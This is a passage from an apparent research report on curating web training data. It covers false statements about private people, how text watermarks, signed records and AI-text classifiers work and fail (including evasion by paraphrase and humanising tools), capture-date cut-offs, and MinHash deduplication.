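*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan) found that personal and organisational sites were seldom mostly machine-written. The mostly machine-written sites tended to be selling something, and many belonged to businesses such as plumbing contractors and clinics. Much of the AI text on sparsely linked sites may therefore be material that names nobody, such as advice about boilers, while people may still write things such as club newsletters themselves.

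However, their method provides little evidence about the smallest sites because it needs 15 English pages with enough prose. About two thirds of the sites with at least one suitable page fell short of that, and a club site with six pages would be excluded. Visokay and colleagues would count a newsletter written by a volunteer and tidied by a chatbot as AI text, but He and Govindan would not count it as a machine-written site.

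Old addresses are another complication. He and Govindan describe cgs.org, which was once the site of a nonprofit research centre and later hosted generic blog posts on topics from weather to tattoos. If a swimming club let its address lapse, a new owner could fill it with machine-written text, and the old links would still point there.

### How to measure false statements about people

A direct study could randomly sample pages from a recent web snapshot, with extra pages from the least linked sites, and keep those that name someone without, say, a Wikipedia entry. Researchers would pick one statement about that person from each page and check it against court records, company registers and newspaper archives. The checkers should not know which pages a classifier had flagged, because knowing could make them look harder for mistakes on those pages.

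They would also have to report the statements they could not check. If 3% of statements proved false and 40% could not be checked, the actual share of false statements would be between 3% and 43%. Counting only the 3% would repeat the weakness of the earlier test.

To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% error rate on human-written pages from a 4% rate on machine-written ones, such a study would need about 1,140 checkable statements from each group. If one page in ten named a private individual, researchers would have to screen roughly 23,000 pages in total to find that many, and more if many statements proved uncheckable.

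For each false statement, they would also need to look for the earliest page containing it. Otherwise they would count the forum post by Tarrowby's neighbour as a human error. Capture dates could help, but the earliest page may never have been crawled.

The other approach is to start from people, by recruiting a few thousand volunteers, searching a snapshot for their names, and asking each volunteer to mark what is wrong. Tarrowby could tell in seconds that the theft story is false, without the newspaper's archive. Some volunteers would let flattering errors pass or deny things that are true, so researchers would still have to check a sample of the answers. The number of pages found for each volunteer would also show how often a corpus contains only one page about someone.

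## Tests of watermarks, signed records and AI-text classifiers

Nobody can check every statement on billions of pages, so a curator may try to find the pages that a model wrote, which is easier. Watermarks require the model developer's cooperation, and signed records require the publisher's. AI-text classifiers require neither, but they can only estimate whether a model wrote a page.

### Watermarks

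The best-documented text watermark in wide use is SynthID-Text, which Google applies to the output of its Gemini chatbot. A language model normally gives every possible next token a probability and then draws one at random. SynthID-Text changes how the draw works, as Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, explain:

1. The software combines the previous four tokens with a secret key and turns them into a random-looking number, the seed.
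2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a knockout tournament. Without the key, nobody can predict these scores.
3. The model draws a set of candidate tokens using its ordinary probabilities. A tournament of three rounds needs eight candidates, some of which may be the same token.
4. The candidates meet in pairs, and the one with the higher score goes through. Ties go either way at random. The last candidate left becomes the next token of the text.

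To test a text, someone with the key recalculates the scores of all its tokens and averages them. Ordinary writing averages about 0.5, because its author chose the words without the key, while watermarked text averages higher. The test doesn't require the model, so it takes little compute.

The watermark is stronger when the model has more choice over the next token. In the first round of the tournament, if the two candidates in a pair are different tokens, the winner's score averages 0.75, the chance that at least one of two fair coins lands heads. If both candidates are the same token, the average stays at 0.5. The expected score is therefore 0.5 + 0.25(1 − *c*), where *c* is the chance of drawing the same token twice. With four equally likely tokens, *c* is 0.25 and the expected score is 0.69. When the model gives one token a 99% probability, the expected score is only 0.505.

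A model summarising a trial can word its transitions in many ways, but there is little room to vary "Tarrowby" or "£40,000". Most of the watermark is therefore in the connecting prose. If another site quoted only the sentence that accuses Joan Tarrowby, the quotation would probably be too short and too predictable to test for the watermark.

Google DeepMind says the technique can be used on as few as three sentences and is more reliable on longer text. A curator would need more than three sentences because they could tolerate very few false positives. Researchers often set the threshold so that 1% of unmarked texts are flagged as marked, which would mean nearly 16 million mistakes in an average Common Crawl snapshot. Reducing that rate to one in a million while still catching half of the marked pages takes roughly four times as much text.

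Editing weakens the watermark quickly. Replacing a token changes its score and the seeds for the next four, so a token counts as evidence only if it and the four before it survive. If an editor replaces 10% of tokens at random, about 59% still count, compared with 33% if the editor replaces 20% and 3% if the editor replaces half. Real edits tend to come in clusters, which leaves longer stretches intact.

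Translation replaces every token, so it should remove the original watermark. *Evaluating the Robustness and Accuracy of Text Watermarking Under Real-World Cross-Lingual Manipulations* (2025) tested three older watermarks and found that paraphrasing the text after translating it did no more damage than translation alone, presumably because little of the watermark was left.

The evidence on paraphrase is more direct but uneven in quality. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, had a small language model reword texts that carried one of three watermarks, including an open version of SynthID-Text. Of the 59 SynthID paraphrases made from a detectable text, 58 lost the mark. However, the detector had already missed 24 of the 30 original texts, which suggests a weak set-up, and Google's own system may behave differently. Tamim and Khan also cite a larger study,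 *WaterPark*, whose figures are probably a better guide. Detection of SynthID-Text in that study fell from 99.8% on untouched text to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing, and detection of every watermark fell below 30% after one rewrite by ChatGPT.

Whoever runs the model holds the watermark key. Google's *SynthID Detector* describes the company's portal, where people upload content and see which passages are likely to carry the watermark. That may suit a teacher checking one essay, but a curator would need a bulk service from every developer, or the keys themselves. Developers have good reason to keep the keys secret, since anyone who had one could forge the watermark or check whether they had removed it.

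Until recently, there were few watermarks to detect. A 2025 test, cited in *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found no statistically significant sign of watermarks in popular public models. This began to change in August 2026, when transparency duties under the EU's AI Act took effect. *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic had signed the EU's marking code and begun to watermark its Claude models' output. Two days later, *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* (Southern, 2026) still described the watermarking as a plan.

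OpenAI followed in October with a narrower scheme. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company will watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, and that API customers can opt in. Sites that generate articles in bulk probably use the API, and their owners have little reason to opt in. Anyone who runs an openly released model can skip the watermarking step.

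Loss of quality is a weak reason not to watermark AI text. Dathathri and colleagues compared about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses, and the rates of positive feedback differed by only 0.01%.

A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote a page, and this will stay true of the machine-written pages already in web archives. The summary that calls Tarrowby a thief dates from 2024, when few models marked their text, so it would carry a mark only if one of those models wrote it.

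A watermark also doesn't show that a model supplied the content. Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that Claude's watermark also appears on text the model only proofread, which the Act exempts. A curator who dropped every marked page could therefore remove the newspaper's trial report because a model had corrected a few commas, yet keep an unmarked summary containing the false account.

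### Signed records

C2PA is a technical standard for recording where a file came from, named after the industry group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. When a camera, an editing program or an AI tool saves a file, it can attach a record of what made the file and any later changes. The software also calculates a hash, a short number that changes if the content changes, and signs the hash and the record with a private key. Anyone can then check who signed the record and recalculate the hash to see whether the content has changed since it was signed.

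A signed record works well for a photograph that is shared as a single file, but a web page usually loses its record when a training pipeline extracts the main text. Even if the record survived, its hash would no longer match, because extraction removes the menus and page code that the hash covered. Publishers can hide a record in the prose as invisible characters, but ordinary text cleaning often deletes them.

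Curators could avoid this problem by checking signatures before extraction. Common Crawl's archive files hold pages as the crawler received them, so a pipeline could verify any signatures there and store the results with the extracted text.

A valid signature would still show only who signed the content and whether anyone has changed it since, so BNN Breaking could have signed the story that ran with Dave Fanning's photograph. Signatures would be more useful for protecting good pages than for finding bad ones. If the newspaper signed its trial report, a curator could keep that page even if a classifier flagged it. Signatures probably wouldn't protect a swimming club's newsletter, because the club is unlikely to sign it.

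### How classifiers work

A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples. Pangram Labs made Open Pangram, the main classifier that Visokay and colleagues used, by further training a general language model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on texts labelled as human-written, AI-edited or fully AI-generated. Given a new English page of at least 50 words, it outputs one of those three labels.

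AI-text classifiers do best on text that resembles their training examples. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained five classifiers on human and machine answers to questions. When tested on answers from the same collection it was trained on, each classifier scored a random machine answer above a random human one at least 99.4% of the time. All five did worse on the study's other collection, which had different subjects and a different model. No detector in the study performed well when both the model and the subjects were new.

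A zero-shot classifier needs no labelled examples. It relies on the tendency of machine text to be more predictable than human text. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a text of *n* tokens is

PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | earlier tokens)).

If a model gives each actual token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. But some subjects are surprising whoever writes about them, so a newsletter item about a bookkeeper who swims the Channel has high perplexity, and a chatbot's account of the same swim would have it too.

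Binoculars, the zero-shot tool that Visokay and colleagues ran alongside Open Pangram, corrects for this with a second language model. It calculates cross-perplexity, which measures how unlikely the second model's predictions at each point are according to the first model's probabilities. It then divides the logarithm of the perplexity by the logarithm of the cross-perplexity. Binoculars flags text with a low ratio because the text is more predictable than its subject would suggest.

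Stock phrases interfere with scores based on how predictable a text's tokens are. Guo and colleagues compared human news text with continuations by a Llama 3 model, using a separate model to measure how probable each token was. At the least expected 15% of positions in each text, the AI's tokens were 9.7 times as probable as the human ones. At high-probability positions, they were only 1.4 times as probable, so averaging over the whole text dilutes the larger difference. Court reports may be especially hard to classify, because a phrase like "pleaded guilty to one count of theft" is predictable whether a reporter or a chatbot writes it.

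Rewording also makes these tools less effective, because replacing an expected word with a rarer synonym makes that token less probable and moves the score towards the human range. Programs that "humanise" AI text can exploit this.

### Error rates on real pages

Visokay and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the human texts in a test collection. They then ran both on English web pages captured before 2022, where nearly every flag is a mistake. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of those pages and Binoculars 3.0%. The rates varied a good deal by type of page:

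| Share of pre-2022 pages wrongly flagged | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .org | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| Most-linked sites | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| Least-linked sites | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| English mixed with another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

Every row except the last covers only English pages. Open Pangram's mistakes tended to cluster within sites, so it may be responding more to page templates than to the prose. A bilingual club site could lose more than a quarter of its pages to false positives. Binoculars performs worst on short pages, and newsletter notices are often short. For pages captured before ChatGPT's release, a curator can avoid these mistakes by relying on the capture date instead of running a classifier.

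Sensitivity depends even more on the text:

| Share of AI text caught | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated, English | 72% | 73% |
| Written jointly by a person and a model, English | 94% | 34% |
| Fully AI-generated, other languages | 36% | 15% |

Open Pangram caught more of the joint texts than of the fully generated ones, but the two sets came from different collections. The fully generated texts were mostly from models of around 2023, while the joint texts came from newer models, which had produced a median of 77% of the tokens.

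Visokay and colleagues did not run Binoculars on non-English pages because it caught so little in other languages. Even Open Pangram's 36% may not apply to a particular language, since 55.5% of the non-English pages in their sample were in languages their test collections did not cover.

Binoculars seems to have done much worse on English web pages than on test collections. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate its sensitivity minus its false positive rate for each group of pages, and the average estimates ranged from −0.06 to 0.04. Flagging pages at random would give zero, so a curator who relied on the 73% would be badly misled.

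The commercial version, Pangram 4, did far better. It flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages and caught 71% of the non-English AI text, which Open Pangram detected poorly. Its overlap with Open Pangram implies that it caught about 87% of the fully generated English text. Pangram Labs charges by the word, so Visokay and colleagues used Pangram 4 only to check their method. Running it on a whole snapshot would cost far more.

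An easier way to cut false positives is to delete a page only when two different classifiers flag it. Open Pangram and Binoculars jointly flagged 0.3% of the old English-language pages, about as many as chance would produce if their mistakes were unrelated. They jointly flagged 58% of the fully generated English texts in the test collection. Binoculars seems to do poorly on web pages, so the two would probably jointly flag a much smaller share of generated text there.

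### Kazakh, edited text and humanised text

*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, October 2026) is a benchmark for AI-text detection in Kazakh, a language that detector makers have mostly ignored. It contains 3,811 passages that existed before ChatGPT's release and 5,597 that nine models wrote, continued, edited or translated.

Five popular free detectors, all trained on English, were close to useless. One flagged 81.4% of the human passages, and another flagged no passages at all, human or machine. Ozaman then used Kazakh text to reset each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of human passages. At that setting, none caught more than 1.3% of the machine text.

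The best zero-shot tool, a version of Binoculars built on Google's Gemma 4 models, caught 50.3% of machine-written passages while flagging 0.8% of human-written ones. The same calculation with a Qwen model caught only 1.3% of machine-written passages.

Training on Kazakh helped a great deal. After Ozaman set the threshold of mDeBERTa, a supervised classifier, on separate human text, the classifier caught 98.8% of text from the models in its training data and wrongly flagged 0.8% of human passages. At the default threshold, it wrongly flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages and 24.4% of those cut to 50 words. Even with the adjusted threshold, it caught only 47% and 63% of the output of two models built for Kazakh, neither of which was in its training data.

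Ozaman, a native speaker, reviewed 52 of the human passages and found defects in 19, such as missing text or wording that read like machine translation. This makes the benchmark a poor guide to how students would fare, but the web text a curator has to filter is in much the same condition.

The benchmark also covered text that is neither plainly human nor plainly machine-written:

| Share of Kazakh passages flagged | mDeBERTa | Binoculars with Gemma 4 |
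|---|---|---|
| Human opening, then machine text | 82.5% | 35.3% |
| Human text polished by a model | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Machine translation from Russian | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Machine text that a second model rewrote to sound human | 100% | 20.3% |

Both tools let through most human text polished with AI, which would help a newspaper whose reporters tidy their stories with a chatbot. Open Pangram, which its developer trained to recognise AI-edited text, would probably flag more of those stories. An accurate report could therefore stay in one corpus and be removed from another because the two were filtered with different classifiers.

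The perfect score on humanised text is less impressive because mDeBERTa had already been trained on text from the model that did the rewriting. Ozaman also used a written prompt to humanise the text, and a commercial humanising program might evade detection better. Operators of machine-written sites may use such programs to get past search engines' spam filters, and corpus filters would then miss more of their pages too.

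### What a filter would delete

Even an accurate AI-text classifier is an inefficient way to remove false claims about people, because most machine-written pages contain none. The rates in the following example are illustrative, except the 24% share of synthetic pages, which Visokay and colleagues estimated for August 2026.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 pages, 240,000 synthetic and 760,000 human-written. A classifier correctly flags 90% of the synthetic pages and wrongly flags 1% of the human-written ones. One false claim about a person appears on each affected page, and 1% of the synthetic pages and 0.5% of the human-written ones are affected. The classifier's errors are independent of whether a page contains a false claim.

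| | Pages | Pages deleted | False claims | False claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 240,000 | 216,000 | 2,400 | 2,160 |
| Human-written | 760,000 | 7,600 | 3,800 | 38 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 223,600 | 6,200 | 2,198 |

The filter deletes 223,600 pages, or 22% of the corpus, and removes 35% of the false claims. Deleting the same number of pages at random would have removed 22% of the claims. Of the pages the filter deletes, 99% contain no such claim.

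Filtering reduces the share of pages with a false claim by less than 35%, from 0.62% to 0.52%. If the curator then restores the corpus to its original size with more pages that passed the same filter, it contains only 17% fewer false claims than at the start.

Of the 4,002 false claims that remain, 3,762 are on human-written pages. Some are ordinary mistakes, and others are AI-generated falsehoods that a person repeated, as Tarrowby's neighbour did in the forum post.

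Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change to the example | Pages deleted | False claims deleted | Deleted pages with no false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 223,600 | 2,198 of 6,200 (35%) | 99.0% |
| Perfect classifier | 240,000 | 2,400 of 6,200 (39%) | 99.0% |
| Sensitivity 72%, false positive rate 4.5% | 207,000 | 1,899 of 6,200 (31%) | 99.1% |
| Sensitivity 36% | 94,000 | 902 of 6,200 (15%) | 99.0% |
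| False claims on 0.5% of synthetic pages | 223,600 | 1,118 of 5,000 (22%) | 99.5% |
| False claims on 4% of synthetic pages | 223,600 | 8,678 of 13,400 (65%) | 96.1% |
| False claims on 10% of synthetic pages | 223,600 | 21,638 of 27,800 (78%) | 90.3% |

A better classifier hardly changes the last column. Only 1% of synthetic pages contain a false claim, so even a perfect classifier deletes 99 harmless pages for each page that has one. When the false positive rate is low, the filter's precision is close to the share of synthetic pages that contain a false claim. If false claims are equally common on synthetic and human-written pages, the filter does no better than random deletion.

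Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on how many harmless pages a curator is willing to lose to remove one false claim. If that number is *k*, the curator should use the filter when its precision is above 1/(*k* + 1). At *k* = 10, roughly 9% of synthetic pages would need to contain a false claim about a person. At *k* = 100, about 1% is enough. A curator who thinks machine-written pages are of little use will choose a high *k*, but the filter then serves mainly to improve data quality, with some protection for individuals as a side effect.

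The real rates are unknown, but the gap between AI-labelled and human-labelled articles in the American newspaper study was about eight to one, which corresponds to the 4% row. Machine-written advice about boilers might hardly ever contain a false claim about a person.

Applying the classifier only to pages about people would spare pages like the ones about boilers. Suppose one in ten pages names a private individual, among synthetic and human pages alike, and all the false claims are on those pages. The filter then deletes 22,360 pages instead of 223,600 and still removes 2,198 false claims. The share of deleted pages with no false claim falls from 99% to 90%. This is a large improvement for the corpus as a whole, and a curator who uses a classifier for this purpose should probably limit it to these pages.

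The filter deletes 20,162 accurate pages about private individuals, 21% of all such pages, whether or not it is restricted to pages that name someone. The restriction spares only pages that name nobody, so it doesn't help the people on the deleted pages. The restricted filter still removes about nine accurate pages about people for every false claim it removes.

Picking out pages about people is also harder than assumed in the example. A program that looks for names will find bylines, politicians and streets, but will miss a page that refers to "a local bookkeeper". The classifier's error rates may also differ on these pages, since many are short notices or formulaic reports.

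A curator could instead check each flagged page before deciding whether to delete it. At the rates in the example, that would be about 36 million pages in an average snapshot, around one in ten of which would contain a false claim. The person or other model doing the checking would also need a source to compare the page with, such as the newspaper's trial report in Tarrowby's case, and the corpus may not contain one.

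## Capture dates and deduplication across crawls

Capture dates let a curator avoid most machine-written text without judging each page's wording. The simplest date filter keeps only text captured before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. A curator who also wants newer pages needs deduplication to handle the many copies and rewordings of the same story.

### A cut-off in late 2022

No model released after the cut-off can have written text archived before then. Earlier models could have, but they seem to have written little of the web. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, ran an AI-text detector over two large corpora built from Common Crawl. Its estimates stayed flat until ChatGPT's release and rose sharply afterwards. The filter does not remove human mistakes, such as a 2015 newspaper report that mixed up two defendants.

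The raw pool behind *DataComp-LM* covers 89 snapshots and ends with week 49 of 2022, according to *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025). A curator could start from that pool and drop the last snapshot, which would still leave plenty of text.

The crawler records the date it captures each page, and FineWeb, the open corpus described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), gives this capture date. The publisher chooses the date printed on the page, so a site owner can print "2019" above text that a chatbot wrote yesterday, but can't add that text to a snapshot from 2019.

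A capture date gives only the latest time someone could have written the text, which may be much older. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) searched the training data of the RedPajama models for versions of heavily edited Wikipedia articles. The developers had included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Recent Common Crawl snapshots contained many old versions.

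A cut-off by capture date also removes old human-written text that the crawler reached late. Small sites probably lose the most. Thomas and colleagues found that the number of sites in their corpora doubled or tripled in 2017, when Common Crawl expanded its coverage, so the crawler may have first captured a 2014 newsletter years after it was published.

Each capture date must be tied to the text as well as its URL, because a new owner can put new material at an old URL. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a practical way to do this for a corpus of German academic web pages. Its pipeline hashes each extracted text, merges identical texts from all crawls, and records when and where the crawler found every copy. This reduced 786 million documents to 111 million while preserving the earliest capture date of each text.

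A snapshot's date may not apply to the text of files that were downloaded again later. For *FinePDFs* (2025), Hugging Face tried to fetch 303 million PDFs that Common Crawl had stored incompletely, and retrieved 162 million. A PDF from an old snapshot may have changed by the time it was fetched again, so the snapshot's date doesn't guarantee that the text existed by then.

### What a cut-off loses about people

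In Joan Tarrowby's case, the cut-off removes the 2024 summary that calls her a thief and keeps the newspaper's accurate report from 2019. It also removes the newsletter's record of her Channel swim, which took place about three years ago.

Other people would fare worse, such as a man charged in 2021 and acquitted in 2023, because the corpus would contain only the charge. It would still describe the Aachen doctor as running his department and people who have since died as alive, and it would omit anyone who became known after 2022. If one person in ten changes jobs each year, about a third of statements about people's jobs would be out of date after four years.

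Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured the effect of old data in general. They trained four models with 1.5 billion parameters on text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They fine-tuned each model on five tasks involving news, tweets and scientific papers, and tested it on material from different years. Scores fell by an average of 0.41 points for each year between the pretraining data and the test material, and by 0.73 points on a news summarisation task. Fine-tuning on material from the same year as the test material did not make up for the loss. In a model with 20 million parameters, the average effect was close to zero. Larger models may therefore be more sensitive to the age of their data, though two model sizes are not much evidence of a trend.

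Thomas and colleagues found the same pattern more recently. They trained 411-million-parameter models, each on text from a single year, and measured how well each predicted text from other years compared with a model trained on the test year. The disadvantage grew steadily with the gap between the years, and it was larger when the test text was newer than the training text, as it is for any model in use.

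Neither study tested facts about individuals. A loss of 0.41 points a year would add up to less than two points over a four-year gap, but an average over news and tweets is a poor guide to whether a model will correctly report that a court acquitted someone. Common tests can also miss such errors. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that a considerable portion of the questions in five widely used factuality benchmarks were outdated, so a model trained on old data may score well by giving answers that used to be right.

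A curator could start with old text and then add recent text in a controlled way. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) updated models month by month on Common Crawl text from 2013 to 2024. Mixing in older text stopped the models from forgetting the older web, but could hurt their performance on fast-changing subjects such as the documentation of PyTorch, a programming library. Statements about people's jobs and court cases probably go out of date in a similar way. Retrieval could supply recent facts instead, but could also bring back the false summary.

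### How MinHash finds copies

Most large pipelines look for near-duplicates with MinHash, which estimates how much wording two pages share without comparing every pair in full. *LSHBloom* (2024) lists GPT-3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 among the models whose developers used it. It works as follows:

1. The software splits each page into shingles, which are overlapping runs of words, usually five. "Joan Tarrowby gave evidence at the trial" has seven words and therefore three shingles.
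2. The similarity of two pages is the number of shingles they share, divided by the number of different shingles on the two pages together. This is the Jaccard similarity, *s* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.
3. To estimate *s*, the software applies a hash function, which turns each shingle into a random-looking number, and stores only the smallest number for each page. Every shingle on the two pages is equally likely to produce the smallest number, and the pages agree only if they share that shingle. They therefore agree with probability *s*.
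4. The software repeats this with many hash functions and divides the results into *b* bands of *r* numbers each. Two pages match if they agree on every number in at least one band.

The pages agree on a whole band with probability *sʳ*, so they fail to agree on any of the *b* bands with probability (1 − *sʳ*)ᵇ. The probability of a match is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *sʳ*)ᵇ.

Penedo and colleagues used 14 bands of 8 numbers. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) used 450 bands of 20, which needs far more computing but separates similar from dissimilar pages more sharply. It then checked the similarity of each matched pair directly. The next table shows the formula's results for both settings. The second column shows how many randomly scattered words an editor would have to replace in one of two identical pages to reduce their similarity to each level.

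| Similarity *s* | Words replaced | Chance of a match, 14 bands of 8 | Chance of a match, 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 in 7 | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| 0.50 | 1 in 13 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.70 | 1 in 26 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 1 in 33 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 1 in 43 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 1 in 60 | 98.8% | nearly 100% |

MinHash is therefore good at removing copied rumours but bad at removing machine paraphrases. Suppose 50 sites carry the story that Tarrowby stole £40,000. Thirty copied the same text word for word, and the other 20 used a model to reword it, so any two versions have a similarity of 0.3. Deduplication reduces the 30 copies to one page, but about four times in five, all 20 paraphrases stay. The corpus then has 21 pages that look like independent confirmation, although they all come from the same mistake.

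FineWeb's software also links matches in chains. If pages A and B both match page C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and B do not match each other. A cluster can therefore contain versions that differ a good deal.

MinHash can also treat pages about different people as duplicates. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* reports that MinHash is very good at finding templated documents, such as licences in which only the names differ. A court might publish 100-word notices that are identical except for the defendant's name, which appears twice. If each name has two words, two such notices share 84 of 108 distinct shingles, for a similarity of 0.78. With FineWeb's settings, they have an 87% chance of matching, and a match removes one defendant's notice as a copy of the other's. If the notices report acquittals, the removed notice may be the only record that clears that defendant.

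### Within one snapshot or across all of them

Common Crawl captures many pages repeatedly, so a curator has to decide whether to remove duplicates only within each snapshot or across all of them. Penedo and colleagues tried both on 96 snapshots. They first worked backwards from the newest snapshot, removing anything that matched a page they had already kept. This removed as much as 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. Models trained on a sample of the result did little better than models trained without deduplication.

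Researchers tested the effect of deduplication across snapshots on one snapshot from 2013. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that deduplication had kept, and another on 171 billion tokens recovered from the text it had removed. The model trained on the removed text did better. The kept text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted writing, probably because good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later snapshots.

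Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and produced clearly better models. The team then tried several lighter ways of removing duplicates across snapshots, such as keeping one page per address, but all made the models worse. They suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing small clusters can do harm. Their tests covered school subjects and common-sense reasoning, so the results don't show which method is better for facts about people.

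When each snapshot is deduplicated separately, a page counts once for every snapshot that captured it. For example, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a state-media corpus whose English part has 79 million articles but only 21 million different addresses, or nearly four captures per address.

The longer a page stays online, the more of these repeats it tends to have. If the crawler captured the newspaper's report on Tarrowby's evidence in 40 snapshots and the false summary in 10, the true account would appear four times as often. But if a newspaper leaves a false accusation online for three years before correcting it, the corpus might contain 30 copies of the accusation and 5 of the correction.

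Hojel and colleagues combined the two approaches by removing identical texts across all 101 snapshots but near-duplicates only within each snapshot. An unchanged page then appears once, while an article and its corrected version can both stay in the corpus if the crawler captured them in different snapshots. In *TiC-LM*, Li and colleagues also removed near-duplicates only within each month, because removing them across months could delete an updated page in which only a few key facts had changed.

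Some developers adjust the weight of repeated text instead of only deleting it. *FineWeb2* removed duplicates across all snapshots in each language, but recorded the size of each cluster and used it to decide how often to repeat the surviving page. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) does something similar for European Portuguese, but limits the weight of very large clusters, which are often spam. Both methods would restore some of a widely copied rumour's influence. SoftDedup, described in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), instead gives common documents less weight.

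### Comparing meaning instead of wording

Meaning-based deduplication could catch the paraphrases that MinHash misses. A model turns each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for pages with similar content, and the software removes pages whose embeddings are very close together. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, suggests that two such methods, SemDeDup and D4, could merge versions of a document that MinHash treats as separate.

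If this worked perfectly on the 50 pages about Tarrowby's supposed theft, one page would remain instead of 21. But the newspaper's true report covers the same trial, woman and £40,000, so its embedding may be almost as close to the false summary as the paraphrases are. A strict threshold would leave many paraphrases in the corpus, and a loose one could delete the true report as a duplicate.

A safer method would use embeddings to link pages without deleting any. A second program could then compare who did what in each linked page. Pages that made the same claim would count as one source, and pages that disagreed would all stay. This is a proposal, and there appears to be no published test of it, or of how often meaning-based deduplication merges true and false accounts of the same person.

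### The earliest copy or the latest

An article and its corrected version are usually near-duplicates. A 400-word article has 396 five-word shingles. If an editor replaces one 20-word sentence with another of the same length, 24 shingles change and 372 stay the same, which gives a similarity of 0.89. With FineWeb's settings, the two versions match 99.9% of the time. Deduplication across snapshots then keeps only one of them.

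Developers choose which copy to keep in different ways. Penedo and colleagues kept a random copy. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) keeps the longest, which would slightly favour an article with a correction note added to the end. *CORTEX* (2026) keeps the copy that comes first in its file order, but applies this rule only to identical texts, so the choice affects the recorded address and date but not the wording. *Olmo 3*, *WanJuan-CC* (2024) and *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) favour the most recent capture.

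Choosing a capture at random tends to keep the false version when the accusation was online for longer than the correction. With 30 captures of the false version and 5 of the corrected one, the correction has a one in seven chance of being kept. If the pipeline merges identical texts first, the chance rises to one in two.

The best measurement of how much the choice of version matters comes from computer code. Chopra ran a widely used deduplication script, which ignores dates, over every version of every file in 306 software projects. The script kept the current version of only 52% of files in a typical project, and 40% in a separate group of ten large, long-running projects. Keeping the newest version in each cluster raised the share to 94% in both groups and added very little text. Chopra did not train any models on the results. Code repositories also record exactly which file each version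 belongs to, and the newest version is usually the one the programmers endorse, but a curator of web pages can't rely on either.

Keeping the earliest capture would protect a true article against later tampering but preserve every accusation that the publisher corrected afterward. Keeping the latest would preserve corrections but let in tampered versions. It can also lose a correction, because the latest capture may be another site's copy of the uncorrected article.

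A third rule would link all the versions and keep the newest one from the original publisher. It would need three steps:

1. Group near-duplicates from all snapshots, and record the address and capture date of each.
2. Work out which address published the article first, from the earliest capture, a credit to a news agency, or a tag in the page's code that names the original.
3. Keep the newest version at that address, and store the dates and addresses of the others.

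The next table compares the three rules. In the last two cases, the crawler captures the altered version last.

| What happens | Keep the earliest | Keep the latest | Keep the original publisher's newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher corrects a false story | False | Corrected | Corrected |
| The publisher corrects it, but the crawler later captures an uncorrected copy elsewhere | False | False | Corrected |
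| The publisher adds an acquittal to its report of a charge | Charge only | Charge and acquittal | Charge and acquittal |
| Another site copies a true story and changes a name | True | False | True |
| A new owner takes over the publisher's address and changes a name | True | False | False |

In theory, the third rule does best in every case but the last. A curator could reduce the risk in that case by comparing successive versions and holding back any in which a name or a verdict had changed until someone had checked it. Most corrections would also change a name or a verdict, so the checking would take some work.

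Parts of this rule are already in use. *RefinedGAW* links different versions from the same address, and *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* keeps the latest version at each address for its search collection. Earlier, *Can Common Crawl reliably track persistent identifier (PID) use over time?* (2018) argued that researchers studying the web over time need to link versions of a page as well as remove copies. But the full rule is still a proposal, and nobody appears to have published a test of whether it keeps more true statements about people than the simpler rules do.

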